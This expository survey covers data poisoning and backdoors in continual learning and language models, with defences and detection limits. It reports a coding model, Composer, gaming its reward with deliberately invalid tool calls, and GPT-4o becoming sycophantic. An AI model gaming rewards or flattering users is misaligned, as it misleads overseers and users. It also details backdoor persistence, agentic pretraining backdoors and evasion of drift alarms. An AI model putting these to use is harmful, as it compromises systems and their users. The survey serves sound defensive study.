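When the model trained on all the tasks at once, the blur ruined accuracy on the poisoned classes and left the others unharmed. In sequential training, the same blur nearly halved accuracy on the first three tasks, whose data were clean. Blurring only half the classes did less harm to old tasks and more to later ones. Pawlak and colleagues suspect the model learned to tell the classes apart by their blur, which made it worse at learning the real differences between them.

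EWC seemed far more resistant, as its average fell only from 33.9% to 32.9% when the whole task was blurred. But even without an attack, it scored only about 18% on the first three tasks by the end, so there was much less accuracy for an attack to remove. When Pawlak and colleagues made LwF's penalty ten times stronger, half-blurred data did less harm to later tasks (7.4 points instead of 12.6) but more harm to earlier ones (7.1 points instead of 3.1).

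The attack has to poison nearly the whole task to work well. Blurring 80% of the images in the affected classes was much less effective than blurring all of them. A buffer of 2,000 stored examples removed the harm to every task except the poisoned one. Pawlak and colleagues point out that this result is too favourable to buffers, because only one task was poisoned, so the stored examples from earlier tasks were certain to be clean.

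*Catastrophic Learning* (Kluss and Bunzel, 2026) studies attacks that damage tasks the model hasn't learned yet. In the simplest one, the attacker gives every image of the current class the label of a class that the model will learn later. When the real images of that class arrive, the model already associates the label with other images. On CIFAR-10, with one class per task, this lowered accuracy on the later class by up to 40 points in a method that adds new parameters for every task. Two methods with replay buffers also lost accuracy on nearly every class.

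Another of their attacks replaces images of the current class with images of the future class and leaves the labels unchanged. This increased forgetting by up to about 25 points in all three methods. However, forgetting was measured on the class whose images the attacker had replaced, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that clean stored examples protect untouched tasks. Subtler changes to one task's images, meant to block learning of the next task, had mixed results and sometimes made that task easier to learn.

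### Why the newest task is a poor test

An operator who has deleted the old data can measure accuracy only on the new task after each update, which can be misleading. In the one-parameter model, honest training stopped at 0.25, where the new task's loss is 0.28. The poisoned run stopped at 1, the optimum for the clean version of the new task, where the loss is zero. The poisoned run would therefore do better in a test on the new task, although its loss on the old task was 16 times that of the honest run.

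Real attacks usually lower accuracy on the new task too. Even BrainWash's cautious version lowered it by almost ten points. But the operator has never trained on this task and doesn't know what accuracy to expect, so a result of 58.8% could just look like a sign that the new classes are hard to tell apart.

The validation data may be poisoned too. Pawlak and colleagues note that operators commonly split each new dataset into a training part and a validation part. If a supplier has blurred the whole dataset, the model is both trained and tested on blurred images. In their experiments, accuracy on this validation data looked reasonable, while accuracy on clean images of the same classes was much lower.

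The direct remedy is to keep some examples from every old task and test the model on them after each update. For small images this takes little computation. Suppose an update trains on 5,000 new images 200 times each, or a million single-image training steps. Each step takes roughly three times as much computation as testing one image, so testing 1,000 images from each of 100 old tasks would add about 3% to the update's computation. At 32 by 32 pixels, those 100,000 images would take up around 300 MB.

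Far fewer test images may be enough to notice a severe attack. With 100 test images and an accuracy of 90%, chance variation has a standard deviation of three percentage points, so a fall to 60% would be unmistakable, but a fall to 85% might be due to chance. The operator should also look at each task separately, since an average can hide the loss of a single task.

The main drawback is having to keep old data. Kirkpatrick and colleagues objected to replay because the number of stored examples grows in proportion to the number of tasks. A test set grows in the same way, though it can be much smaller. Han and colleagues give both privacy and memory as reasons why old data may be unavailable. A hospital that must delete patients' scans after training can't keep even 100 of them for testing. An operator who is allowed to keep old examples also has to protect them, because an attacker who obtained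 the test set could design poison that preserves the model's answers on those examples.

### Finding and undoing a poisoned task

Some defences need no old data. Pawlak and colleagues save a copy of the model before each task, train on the task, and then test whether the model changed in a suspicious way. If it did, they restore the copy and skip the task.

The test runs the task's images through the model before and after training and measures how much the average activity in each layer has changed. The running total of these changes, plotted from the first layer to the last, forms a line that tends to rise more steeply for poisoned tasks. The threshold is the slope of the steepest line from several training runs on an early task that the operator trusts.

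This test caught 80% of the attacks that blurred a whole task and 60% of those that blurred half the classes, and wrongly flagged about 2% of clean tasks. A lower threshold caught 80% of the half-blurred tasks but also flagged 20% of the clean ones. False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. If one task in 100 is poisoned with half-blurred data, the higher threshold will average 0.6 correct alarms and 2.2 false ones per 100 tasks, so most of the tasks it discards will be clean.

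An unusually large change can also come from an honest task, if that task pulls the model back after a poisoned one has pushed it far off course. In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) therefore combine the last two updates into a score that cancels the influence of everything before them. If the score is far above its recent average, they discard both tasks, since either could be the poisoned one. In tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 10 of 100 tasks poisoned, the score revealed all ten attacks. On CIFAR-100, where they trained only the last layer of an existing network, test accuracy stayed fairly stable and gave no clear sign of the attacks.

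Isolating each attack also removes an honest task from the training data. An attacker could exploit this by sending obvious poison right after a task they want the model to miss.

Hu and Duan also proved that, for penalty-based learners using linear models, their defence limits the error left by K tasks with falsified labels to at most the order of K²/T after T tasks. For ten poisoned tasks, this bound is ten times smaller after 1,000 tasks than after 100. But if the attacker poisons a fixed share of all tasks and keeps pushing in a consistent direction, in some cases no penalty can guarantee that the model converges. Such poisoning looks just like a genuine change in the tasks. A federated server has the same difficulty when it can't tell attackers from a minority of clients with unusual data.

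### How realistic is the attacker's access?

These attacks make very different assumptions about what the attacker can obtain.

| Attack | Access to the model | Control of new data | Access to other tasks' data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbasi and colleagues | Full | All of one task in the main tests | None |
| Han and colleagues | Full | All of one task | All earlier tasks |
| Liu and Ditzler, strongest version | Full | 1% to 5% of two tasks | The targeted task |
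| Liu and Ditzler, weakest version | None | 1% to 5% of two tasks | Similar examples from the targeted task |
| Pawlak and colleagues | None | Nearly all of one task | None |
| Kluss and Bunzel, swapped labels or images | None | All of one task | A label or images from a later task |

Full access to the model is probably the hardest to get. BrainWash needs the model as it stands just before the poisoned task. An attacker can download a public model that a company is about to fine-tune, but that copy is out of date after the company's first private update. Kluss and Bunzel list more direct routes, including a malicious employee, a break-in at the database server, and a contractor who does the training. Someone with that much access might have easier ways to do harm. An insider may not even need to alter any data. Sharshar, Kumar and Guizani (2026) found in *Amnesia* that controlling which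 stored examples a model replays is enough to cause forgetting.

An attacker could plausibly control a whole task in continual learning, because one supplier's data may arrive as a separate batch and be all that the model trains on for a while. If the same data made up 5% of a large fixed dataset, the supplier could poison only that 5%. Pawlak and colleagues base their attack on the separate-batch situation, and the attack requires no technical skill beyond blurring images. An operator can make the attack harder by mixing several suppliers' data in each update, because it loses most of its effect once a fifth of the images in the affected classes are clean.

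Members of the public usually have less control than a supplier. *Life-long phishing attack detection using continual learning* applies EWC to detecting phishing, the use of fake messages or websites to steal passwords. Criminals create the phishing material that a detector has to learn from, so they can influence its training every day. But they don't normally choose the labels, see the model or supply a whole batch. The weakest version of PACOL is the attack in the table closest to their position, and EWC lost less than four points under it.

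## Poison that survives later training

The attacks in the previous section use new data to destroy old abilities. A backdoor, by contrast, has to keep working while the model trains on data the attacker doesn't control, so forgetting helps the defender.

### Ordinary backdoors fade

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) planted three standard backdoors in an image classifier as it learned the first of five tasks made from CIFAR-10. One was BadNets, one used a trigger that varies from image to image, and one left the labels of the poisoned images correct. The classifier then learned the other four tasks from clean data, using Learning without Forgetting.

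At first, the classifier labeled a picture of a dog with the trigger as "cat", as the attacker intended. After training on two or three more tasks, it labeled the picture "dog" again. Heat maps showed that the part of the picture that most influenced the label had shifted from the trigger in the corner to the dog's face.

The backdoors took time to fade, however. Averaged over the five tasks, they still succeeded 73% to 75% of the time. That average includes the early tasks, when the backdoors were fresh, so the final rates must have been lower. But an operator can't assume that training on a few clean tasks will remove a backdoor completely.

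### Why protected parameters keep a backdoor

A backdoor fades when later tasks overwrite the parameters it depends on. Penalty methods such as EWC are designed to prevent overwriting, and the penalty applies to poisoned values as it does to clean ones. Suppose poison has moved a parameter from 0 to 1, and training on a later clean task would return it to 0 without a penalty. With the penalty strength used earlier, λF = 3, the parameter stops at 0.75, so three quarters of the attacker's change survives.

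EWC protects an ordinary backdoor much less than this because it estimates importance from the training examples. If only 5% of them contain the trigger, a parameter that matters only for the trigger might get a twentieth of the importance. λF would then be 0.15, and the parameter would fall to 0.13. A backdoor would therefore last longer in parameters that also matter for the clean examples.

Guo and colleagues measured how little such parameters change. After the first task, they picked 200 neurons (units of the network, each with its own parameters) that were important for it, and 200 at random. Over the next four tasks, the parameters of the important neurons changed by 0.05 on average, and those of the random neurons by 0.36.

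This gap probably arose because each task used mostly its own neurons. The largest overlap between two tasks was 6.4%, so later tasks could be learned with little change to the neurons used for the first. Penalties on individual parameters can't explain the gap, because the test used A-GEM, which relies on stored examples instead. Penalties do make the network as a whole more stable. In a separate test on handwritten digits, the overall change between tasks was 3.93 with EWC, which uses penalties, and 9.52 with A-GEM.

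Giving each task its own parameters can preserve a backdoor even better. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) points out that freezing a task's parameters after training also freezes any backdoor in them.

### Two attacks designed to last

Guo and colleagues used these observations to design two persistent attacks. In the blind task backdoor, the victim trains with code that the attacker has tampered with. During training, the code adds triggers to some images and changes how the error is calculated, so that the model learns the backdoor in every task without losing much accuracy on earlier tasks.

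In the latent task backdoor, the attacker controls the training of one task and has no influence on the others. The attacker ranks the neurons by an importance measure like the one EWC uses to prevent forgetting, then builds the backdoor into some of the top 2% or so.

Guo and colleagues tested the latent attack on six continual-learning methods, three datasets and two network designs. Its success rate ranged from 82% to 95% and averaged about 90%, while ordinary accuracy fell by around five points or less on average. In a direct comparison on CIFAR-10, the blind attack averaged 92% and the latent attack averaged 90%. When the researchers put the backdoor in random neurons instead, it failed from the second task onwards.

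The latent attack also worked on a text classifier that learned to sort newsgroup posts over ten successive tasks. The trigger, a baseball player's name, was planted in the first task, and the attack still succeeded 85% of the time in the tenth. None of the main tests had more than ten tasks, so they can't show whether the backdoor would survive hundreds of updates.

One existing defence lowered the latent attack's success rate only from 90% to 89.5%, and another lowered it only to 88%. But the attacker knew which defences would be used and had trained the model specifically to evade them.

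Both attacks require the attacker to tamper with the training code or control the whole training of one task, not just supply data. A company that buys data but trains its own model from scratch with code it has checked is not exposed to either attack. Continuing to train a downloaded pre-trained model is riskier, because a stranger may have controlled the earlier training.

### Replay as repetition

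A replay buffer can preserve a backdoor by repeatedly retraining the model on poisoned examples. Suppose a buffer of 500 items includes 10 poisoned ones, and each training step replays 32 items at random, for an average of 0.64 poisoned items per step. Over 10,000 steps, the model trains on poisoned items about 6,400 times, or 640 times each. If the operator trains on new data for five epochs, a poisoned example that never enters the buffer is used only five times.

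Poisoning every task doesn't guarantee a strong backdoor. Lin and colleagues poisoned 5% of the examples in each task and tested five methods, each with a buffer of 500 stored examples. With BadNets on CIFAR-100, the attack success rate ranged from 0.8% to 45%. ER-ACE had the lowest rate on CIFAR-100 but the highest on CIFAR-10, at 52%. Each figure comes from a single run, but such large differences suggest that how a method uses its buffer matters as well as what the buffer contains.

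### What the buffer admits

A random buffer gives every example in the stream the same chance of being stored. Once a buffer of 500 examples is full, the nth example in the stream enters it with probability 500/n and replaces a stored example chosen at random. On average, the buffer therefore contains the same share of poisoned examples as the stream. A class-balanced buffer instead reserves an equal number of places for each class and fills them with examples chosen at random from that class.

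Random and balanced buffers hold very different records when some classes are rare. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (Ariffin, Haris and colleagues, 2026) uses a network traffic dataset with eight classes. Of its 683,167 training records, 523,263 are benign and only seven record the Heartbleed attack. A random buffer of 500 would hold about 383 benign records and almost certainly no Heartbleed records. A balanced buffer of the same size would have 62 places per class and could keep all seven.

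The balanced rule would also admit poisoned records labelled as a rare class. If an attacker added seven false records labelled as Heartbleed, the random buffer would have a 0.5% chance of admitting any of them. The balanced buffer would admit all seven, and half of the Heartbleed records the model replayed would be false.

Balancing the buffer has the opposite effect on poison in a common class. A hundred false records labelled as benign would occupy an average of 0.07 places in the random buffer and 0.01 in the balanced one. A balanced buffer is therefore safer against an attacker who wants intrusions to pass as benign traffic, but riskier against one who wants to spoil the detection of a rare intrusion.

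### Corrupted buffers in intrusion detection

Ariffin and colleagues tested an attack that writes directly to the buffer, bypassing its admission rules. Their intrusion detector learned the eight classes two at a time and stored 1%, 5% or 10% of each class's training records.

In the label-flipping test, the attacker gave every record in the buffer a wrong label. Accuracy fell from 99.95% to 0.53% even with the smallest buffer. The same detector scored 0.52% with no buffer, about the share of test records in the last two classes it learned. Flipping the labels therefore did roughly the same damage to accuracy as deleting the buffer. An operator would notice such a large drop at once, but the researchers tested only this extreme case and not buffers with some of the labels flipped.

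A backdoor was much harder to notice. The attacker changed the timing values in some of the stored records and labelled those records as benign. Overall accuracy was still 99.9% with the 1% buffer and 97.8% with the 10% buffer. In six of nine measurements, 95% to 100% of the intrusions with the altered timing passed as benign.

The other three measurements gave impossible success rates above 100%. Ariffin and colleagues estimated the rate by comparing errors in a poisoned run with errors in a clean one, and this method is unreliable when the poisoned sample is small or the same class is attacked twice.

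An operator could record a cryptographic hash of each example when it enters the replay buffer, then check the hash before every replay. This would detect later tampering, but not an example that was already poisoned when it arrived.

### Purifying new data

Lin and colleagues' defence looks for poisoned examples before the model learns from them. It removes individual examples and tries to recover the useful ones, whereas the defences in the previous section discard whole tasks. It relies on a pre-trained image network that stays unchanged and adds a small module, called an expert, for each task.

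For each class, the defence uses the network's internal features to divide the images into two groups. Images with the same trigger should have similar features, so it sets aside the more tightly packed group. It keeps the whole class if the two groups are similar in size and the class isn't unusually large, because a clean class can also contain two natural groups.

The new expert trains on the images that remain. The system then predicts new labels for the images it set aside. An image returns to training with its new label if its gradient points in nearly the same direction as the typical gradient for that class. When the finished model receives an image, it uses the expert with the most similar class average.

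With 5% poison in every task, this defence kept the attack success rate between 0.07% and 1.2% on three datasets for three attacks, including a version of the latent task backdoor. On CIFAR-100 with BadNets, its ordinary accuracy was 90.9%, compared with 75.3% for the best of the 11 other methods. That comparison favours the new defence, because its experts trained for six passes over the data and the others were set to train for one. The main results also come from single runs.

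In a test with three runs, removing both purification and recovery raised the backdoor's success rate from 0.08% to 27.5%, although accuracy stayed near 90%. When only recovery was removed, the success rate was only 0.14%, and accuracy was 91.4%, compared with 91.2% with both steps in place. In a separate step-by-step test, however, recovery raised accuracy from 61.8% to 90.7%. The evidence for filtering out suspicious images is therefore much stronger than the evidence for putting some of them back. An attacker might avoid the filter by using varied triggers that don't produce a tight group.

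### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested the assumption that one attacker's contribution is negligible in the large collections of text used to train language models. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models generally received more text, but the number of poisoned documents was always 100, 250 or 500. Each poisoned document contained a trigger followed by gibberish.

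A hundred poisoned documents didn't create a working backdoor, but 250 caused models of every size tested to produce gibberish after the trigger. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At each size, the backdoor reached an 80% success rate with 50 to 90 poisoned examples. A formula they fitted to the results implies that a dataset 100 times as large requires only about five more poisoned examples, though they caution that other formulas could fit the same data.

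### What further clean training does

In most of these runs, poison was spread throughout training. To see what happens after poisoning stops, Souly and colleagues planted a similar language-switching backdoor in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued training it on clean text. The backdoor's success rate fell slowly. In one test, it fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further drop of the same size took many more steps than the last.

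Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Just after poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes also made the model switch language. This soon stopped during clean training, so a tester was less likely to discover the backdoor by accident.

Fine-tuning did more to remove backdoors. When Llama 3.1 8B received all its poison at the start of fine-tuning, further training on up to 100,000 clean examples brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. Souly and colleagues needed far fewer examples when they trained directly against the unwanted behaviour, by showing the models German questions with English answers. A hundred such examples reduced the success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it almost to zero in Pythia. But an operator who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't easily write examples against it.

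Some backdoors survive a full course of clean training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text for models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They then used only clean data to train the models as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run the attacker's chosen program when a request contained a certain kind of file path.

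Hu and colleagues gave each agent 32 attempts at every request and counted the attack as successful if any attempt included the malicious command. For the largest model, the success rate was 92.0% after the first stage of clean training and 92.7% after the last. The rate was 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. A different trigger, made of unusual characters, worked on only 10.5% of requests even in the largest model. These results probably differ from Souly and colleagues' because this clean training taught the agents new skills without directly countering the backdoor.

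In these experiments, a small number of poisoned documents also seems to be much less effective when the behaviour is complex and has to survive several later stages of training, which limits the near-constant-number result. Poisoning 0.1% of the text took about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, ten times as many as the gibberish backdoor needed, the unusual characters triggered the command for only 1.4% of requests. This figure comes from a single run, and the file-path trigger might have done better.

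### Why more clean data gives so little dilution

Dilution does reduce general damage to a model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much corrupted text raises a language model's perplexity on clean text. The relative increase was approximately

C × ε^a

where ε is the poisoned share and C and a depend on the model and the amount of training. If a were 1, halving the poisoned share would halve the damage. An attacker who wants to make a model worse in general therefore needs more poison as the dataset grows.

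A backdoor is different because, as in the sketch experiment described earlier, clean examples rarely contradict it. Ordinary text almost never contains the trigger.

Suppose that one parameter controls a model's response to the trigger, that each poisoned document moves it 1% of the remaining distance towards the attacker's chosen value, and that clean documents do not change it. A hundred poisoned documents then move it 63% of the way and 250 move it 92%, whether the model also trains on a million clean documents or a billion.

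In a real network, clean text disturbs the parameter slightly, which would explain why the backdoor fades after the poison stops. Poison spread throughout training can repeatedly restore it. Another reason clean data dilutes the poison only weakly, according to Souly and colleagues, is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the smaller share of poison.

Clean data can still overwhelm a very small amount of poison. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) measured how often a fine-tuned model adopted a planted habit of answering "Michael" in German. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the highest rate in each run was between 42% and 62%, even with 400,000 clean examples. With 500 poisoned examples, adding clean ones weakened the effect once each training step used fewer than one poisoned example on average. With 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B learned the habit from 500 poisoned examples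 but not from 400.

The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the model. With a training set of 30,000 examples, Gemma 3 4B reached an average peak rate of 4.7% with 1,500 poisoned examples and 42.7% with 3,000. As poison replaced more of the clean examples in a training set of fixed size, the rate rose at first and then fell.

A growing dataset can help an attacker if the share of poisoned documents stays the same. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 poisoned documents were too few to create a backdoor, but 250 were enough. If one document in every ten million is poisoned, a collection of one billion documents would contain 100 poisoned documents, and growing it to 2.5 billion would raise that number to 250.

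## Live data and the problem of telling drift from attack

A system that trains on data from its users has a dataset that keeps growing, and anyone who can use the system can add to it. The operator expects the data to change, since keeping up with change is the reason for training on live data. To notice an attack, the operator has to distinguish it from drift, the natural change over time in the data a model receives.

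### False reports to Gmail's spam filter

Bursztein, who led research on abuse at Google, reports in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". The attackers were therefore supplying labels as well as messages. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, after the efforts around 2016 mentioned earlier. Bursztein doesn't say whether any of them made the filter worse.

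One of the three precautions Bursztein recommends is to limit how many examples each user can contribute. If 1,000 accounts each file 500 false reports, a limit of five per account reduces the total from 500,000 to 5,000. The attacker can respond by getting more accounts, and Bursztein observes that limits on what one account can do have helped create a black market in accounts.

Another check is to run the new filter alongside the old one on the same mail and see how much their decisions differ. The operator can also keep a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal messages, which every new version must classify correctly before release. These two checks examine what training did to the model, so they can work even if the poisoned reports looked normal. But the golden dataset covers only attacks that somebody has already collected.

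### What is known about Tay

People often cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a case of data poisoning. Microsoft put Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and took it down within 24 hours because it was posting racist and sexist messages. Microsoft had promised on the bot's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*.

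A Microsoft spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft also apologised for not foreseeing the abuse. But the BBC's Dave Lee noted in *Tay* that the company didn't explain exactly what the vulnerability was.

It is therefore unclear whether users' messages ever changed the model's parameters, as they must have for Tay to be a case of data poisoning. According to eWeek, Tay began by parroting users and went on to produce offensive posts of its own. Parroting requires no training. The other posts might be a result of retraining, but a bot could also write them by drawing on stored recent messages, without any change to its parameters.

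On 30 March, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter while testing it, and the bot posted about drugs, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Nobody outside the company can tell whether those posts came from the earlier conversations unless they know what Microsoft had changed in the meantime.

### Changing a language model through ratings

Chatbot users can often rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and some developers train on these ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can exploit this, even though users can only rate what the model writes. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then gives a thumbs-up whenever it picks the false one.

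The random choice matters because training on ratings makes approved answers more likely. If the model never gave the false answer, there would be nothing to approve, and if it always did, approval would change it very little.

In the main tests, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them from the attacker. The testers then asked the model about the same subject without the instruction to choose at random.

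| False content | Chosen in multiple-choice questions before attack | Chosen after attack | Given in open answers after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal is real | 5% | 51% to 65% | Attack failed |
| False financial news | 34% | 81% | Attack failed |
| Code that skips a security check | Not reported | 53% | 60% |

The multiple-choice results make the attack look stronger than it would be in ordinary use. A model that picks a false statement from two options may never produce it unprompted. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, the model gave false answers to open-ended questions only 16% of the time. The insecure code is more worrying because it did appear in open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest it is easier to make a model favor something it can already do than to make it contradict what it has learned.

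Honest ratings diluted the attack only slightly. With 100 poisoned ratings among about 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Souly and colleagues similarly found that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays nearly constant as the training set grows. The explanation is probably the same, since honest users' ratings seldom concern the attacker's subject.

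The attack depended more on the training method than Hillel and colleagues suggest. The results above used KTO, which learns from individual ratings. With DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, they report effects of 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. These effects are far weaker than those with KTO, though they call them comparable. Limiting the number of ratings per user would also make the attack harder, though not impossible. With a limit of ten, an attacker would need 20 accounts to submit 200 ratings.

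### What OpenAI and Cursor say about live feedback

OpenAI has confirmed that it trains on ratings from ChatGPT users. Its update of 25 April 2025, which added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal, caused GPT-4o to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it believes that this addition and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

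Nobody attacked the model, but the incident shows how a harmful change can pass pre-release checks. Automated test results were generally good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April. A poisoning attack might pass in the same way if nobody had thought to test for its effects, and users would be slower to notice it if it affected only one subject.

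Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains on live feedback much more often. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, online by October 2025) describes a Cursor model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. The company takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step. According to the post, most other providers train on fixed datasets or use paid labellers.

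The post illustrates the training signal with a simple reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and zero if the model shows nothing. Showing a suggestion has a positive average reward only if users accept it more than 25% of the time. Suppose genuine users accept a certain insecure suggestion 20% of the time. The average reward is 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.8 = −0.05, so the model learns not to show it. If fake users who always accept the suggestion make up 7% of those who see it, the acceptance rate rises to 25.6% and the model learns to show it. For code that few people write, that 7% might be only a handful of accounts. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated than this example.

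By March 2026, Cursor was using a similar method for Composer, a model for longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company can release a new version every five hours, after testing that it hasn't become significantly worse. The model has found ways to exploit the reward. At one point, it learned to make deliberately invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor was discarding examples with invalid calls instead of penalising them.

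Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make this kind of cheating easier to catch, because people trying to get work done don't tolerate it. Their argument depends on users being honest. Neither of Cursor's posts discusses users who deliberately give false feedback.

### A limit on any detector

An operator might watch the incoming data and sound an alarm when they look unusual. How well this can work depends on how different attacked data are from naturally drifting data. The usual measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two kinds of data give to any event. It is 0 if they are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. For a detector with false-alarm rate α,

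probability of catching the attack ≤ α + total variation distance

The proof treats the alarm sounding as an event. Its probability is α with natural data, so with attacked data it is at most α plus the total variation distance between the two distributions.

Suppose an operator sorts weeks by how much the data changed from the week before.

| Change in the data | Weeks with natural drift | Weeks with an attack |
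|---|---|---|
| Small | 70% | 60% |
| Medium | 25% | 30% |
| Large | 5% | 10% |

The distance is 0.10 because the probability of any event differs by at most ten percentage points between the two columns. An alarm that sounds only after large changes has a false-alarm rate of 5% and catches 10% of attacks, below the limit of 15% at that rate. If it also sounds after medium changes, it catches 40% of attacks, exactly the new limit, but gives a false alarm in 30% of normal weeks.

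An attacker who imitates natural drift perfectly reduces the distance to zero, and the detector is then no better than an alarm that goes off at random in a share α of all weeks. A better algorithm can't improve on this limit, but more information can. For example, a sudden rise in "not spam" reports is more suspicious if most of them come from accounts created yesterday. Watching for longer may also help. If the weeks are independent, though, the distance grows at most in proportion to their number, so it can't exceed 0.5 over five weeks like those in the table.

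The limit also assumes that the operator knows how natural drift behaves. But the operator has to estimate this from past data, which may contain attacks and won't include legitimate changes that have never happened before, such as the launch of a popular new product.

### Slow attacks and moving baselines

An alarm needs baseline data to compare with the newest data. Suppose one class makes up 20% of a system's training examples, and the alarm sounds if that share differs from the baseline by more than 6 percentage points. An attacker adds enough examples to raise the share by 3 points every week.

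| Week | Share of the class | Change from last week | Change from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 3 points | 3 points |
| 2 | 26% | 3 points | 6 points |
| 3 | 29% | 3 points | 9 points |
| 10 | 50% | 3 points | 30 points |

If the operator updates the baseline every week, the alarm never sounds, even though the class makes up half of all examples by week ten. If the baseline stays fixed at 20%, the alarm sounds in week three. But it would also sound if honest users had caused the same change, and it would keep sounding until the share fell or somebody reset the baseline. An operator who resets it without investigating lets the attacker raise the share by another 6 points before the alarm sounds again.

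A compromise is to compare each week with the one four weeks earlier. The attacker in the example would set off this alarm in week three too, if the first weeks are compared with the original 20%. A more patient attacker could add 1.5 points a week, or exactly 6 points in four weeks, and reach 50% after 20 weeks without setting it off. In general, an alarm with a threshold of h points and a baseline k weeks old allows an attacker to add h/k points a week indefinitely. A larger k slows the attacker down but causes more false alarms from honest drift.

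Looking at the examples may distinguish drift from attack when statistics about the class share can't. Suppose the attacker's examples have wrong labels and account for the whole rise from 20% to 29%. They then make up 9/29, or about 31%, of the class. If a trusted employee checks 20 examples drawn at random from the class, the chance that none of them is mislabeled is 0.69²⁰, or less than 0.1%. This check works for spam, where a person can usually tell whether a label is right, but less well for ratings of a chatbot's answers, because an honest user may like an answer that the employee dislikes.

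### Attacks that leave accuracy unchanged

An operator who monitors accuracy instead of the data can miss the preparation for an attack. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack with two phases. In the first phase, slightly altered images make the model sensitive to one batch of data while the model's accuracy stays within a normal range. In the second, the model trains on that batch and its accuracy collapses in a single step.

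The mathematics of one training step explains how this is possible. If the learning rate is β, the change in the model's error on ordinary test data is approximately

−β × (gradient on test data · gradient on the batch)

The dot product is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions. Normally they do, so the error falls, for example by 0.2 when β = 0.1 and the product is 2. The attacker first moves the model to a point where the error is still low but the product is strongly negative. If the product is −20 and β is still 0.1, the formula gives a rise of 2.

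Pang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a model that had trained on clean images for 20,000 steps. After 1,000 steps of preparation, its accuracy was 82.1%, and one more step on a clean batch lowered it to 27.7%. Inspecting that final batch would not have revealed the attack. Without the preparation, a single poisoned batch lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 72.1%.

The attacker needs a lot of access. It must know the model's current parameters and which batch will come last, and it must be able to alter the data as they arrive. Even if it altered every image during the preparation, only 4.8% of all the training data would be poisoned, but it would have to control the whole stream for 1,000 steps. An operator who tests each version before release would notice the collapse before users did. Reverting to the previous version wouldn't be enough, however, because that version is already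 sensitive to the batch.

### Comparing the model with an older copy

*Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) proposed a defence that uses a copy of the model saved earlier in training. The system measures how much the old and current models' outputs differ on each new image. The difference tends to be larger for poisoned images, because the attacker designed them to affect the current model. The system then slightly alters suspicious images to reduce the current model's error on them, and stops once the two models' outputs are close enough.

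The baselines were standard training, gradient clipping (which limits the size of each training step) and a method that corrects every image whether or not it looks suspicious. The model started with 86.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Accuracy with clean data | After the preparation | After the final batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 75.7% | 50.4% |
| Gradient clipping | 86.2% | 79.7% | 75.1% |
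| Correcting every image | 77.2% | 80.1% | 75.3% |
| Correcting suspicious images | 84.7% | 81.2% | 77.3% |

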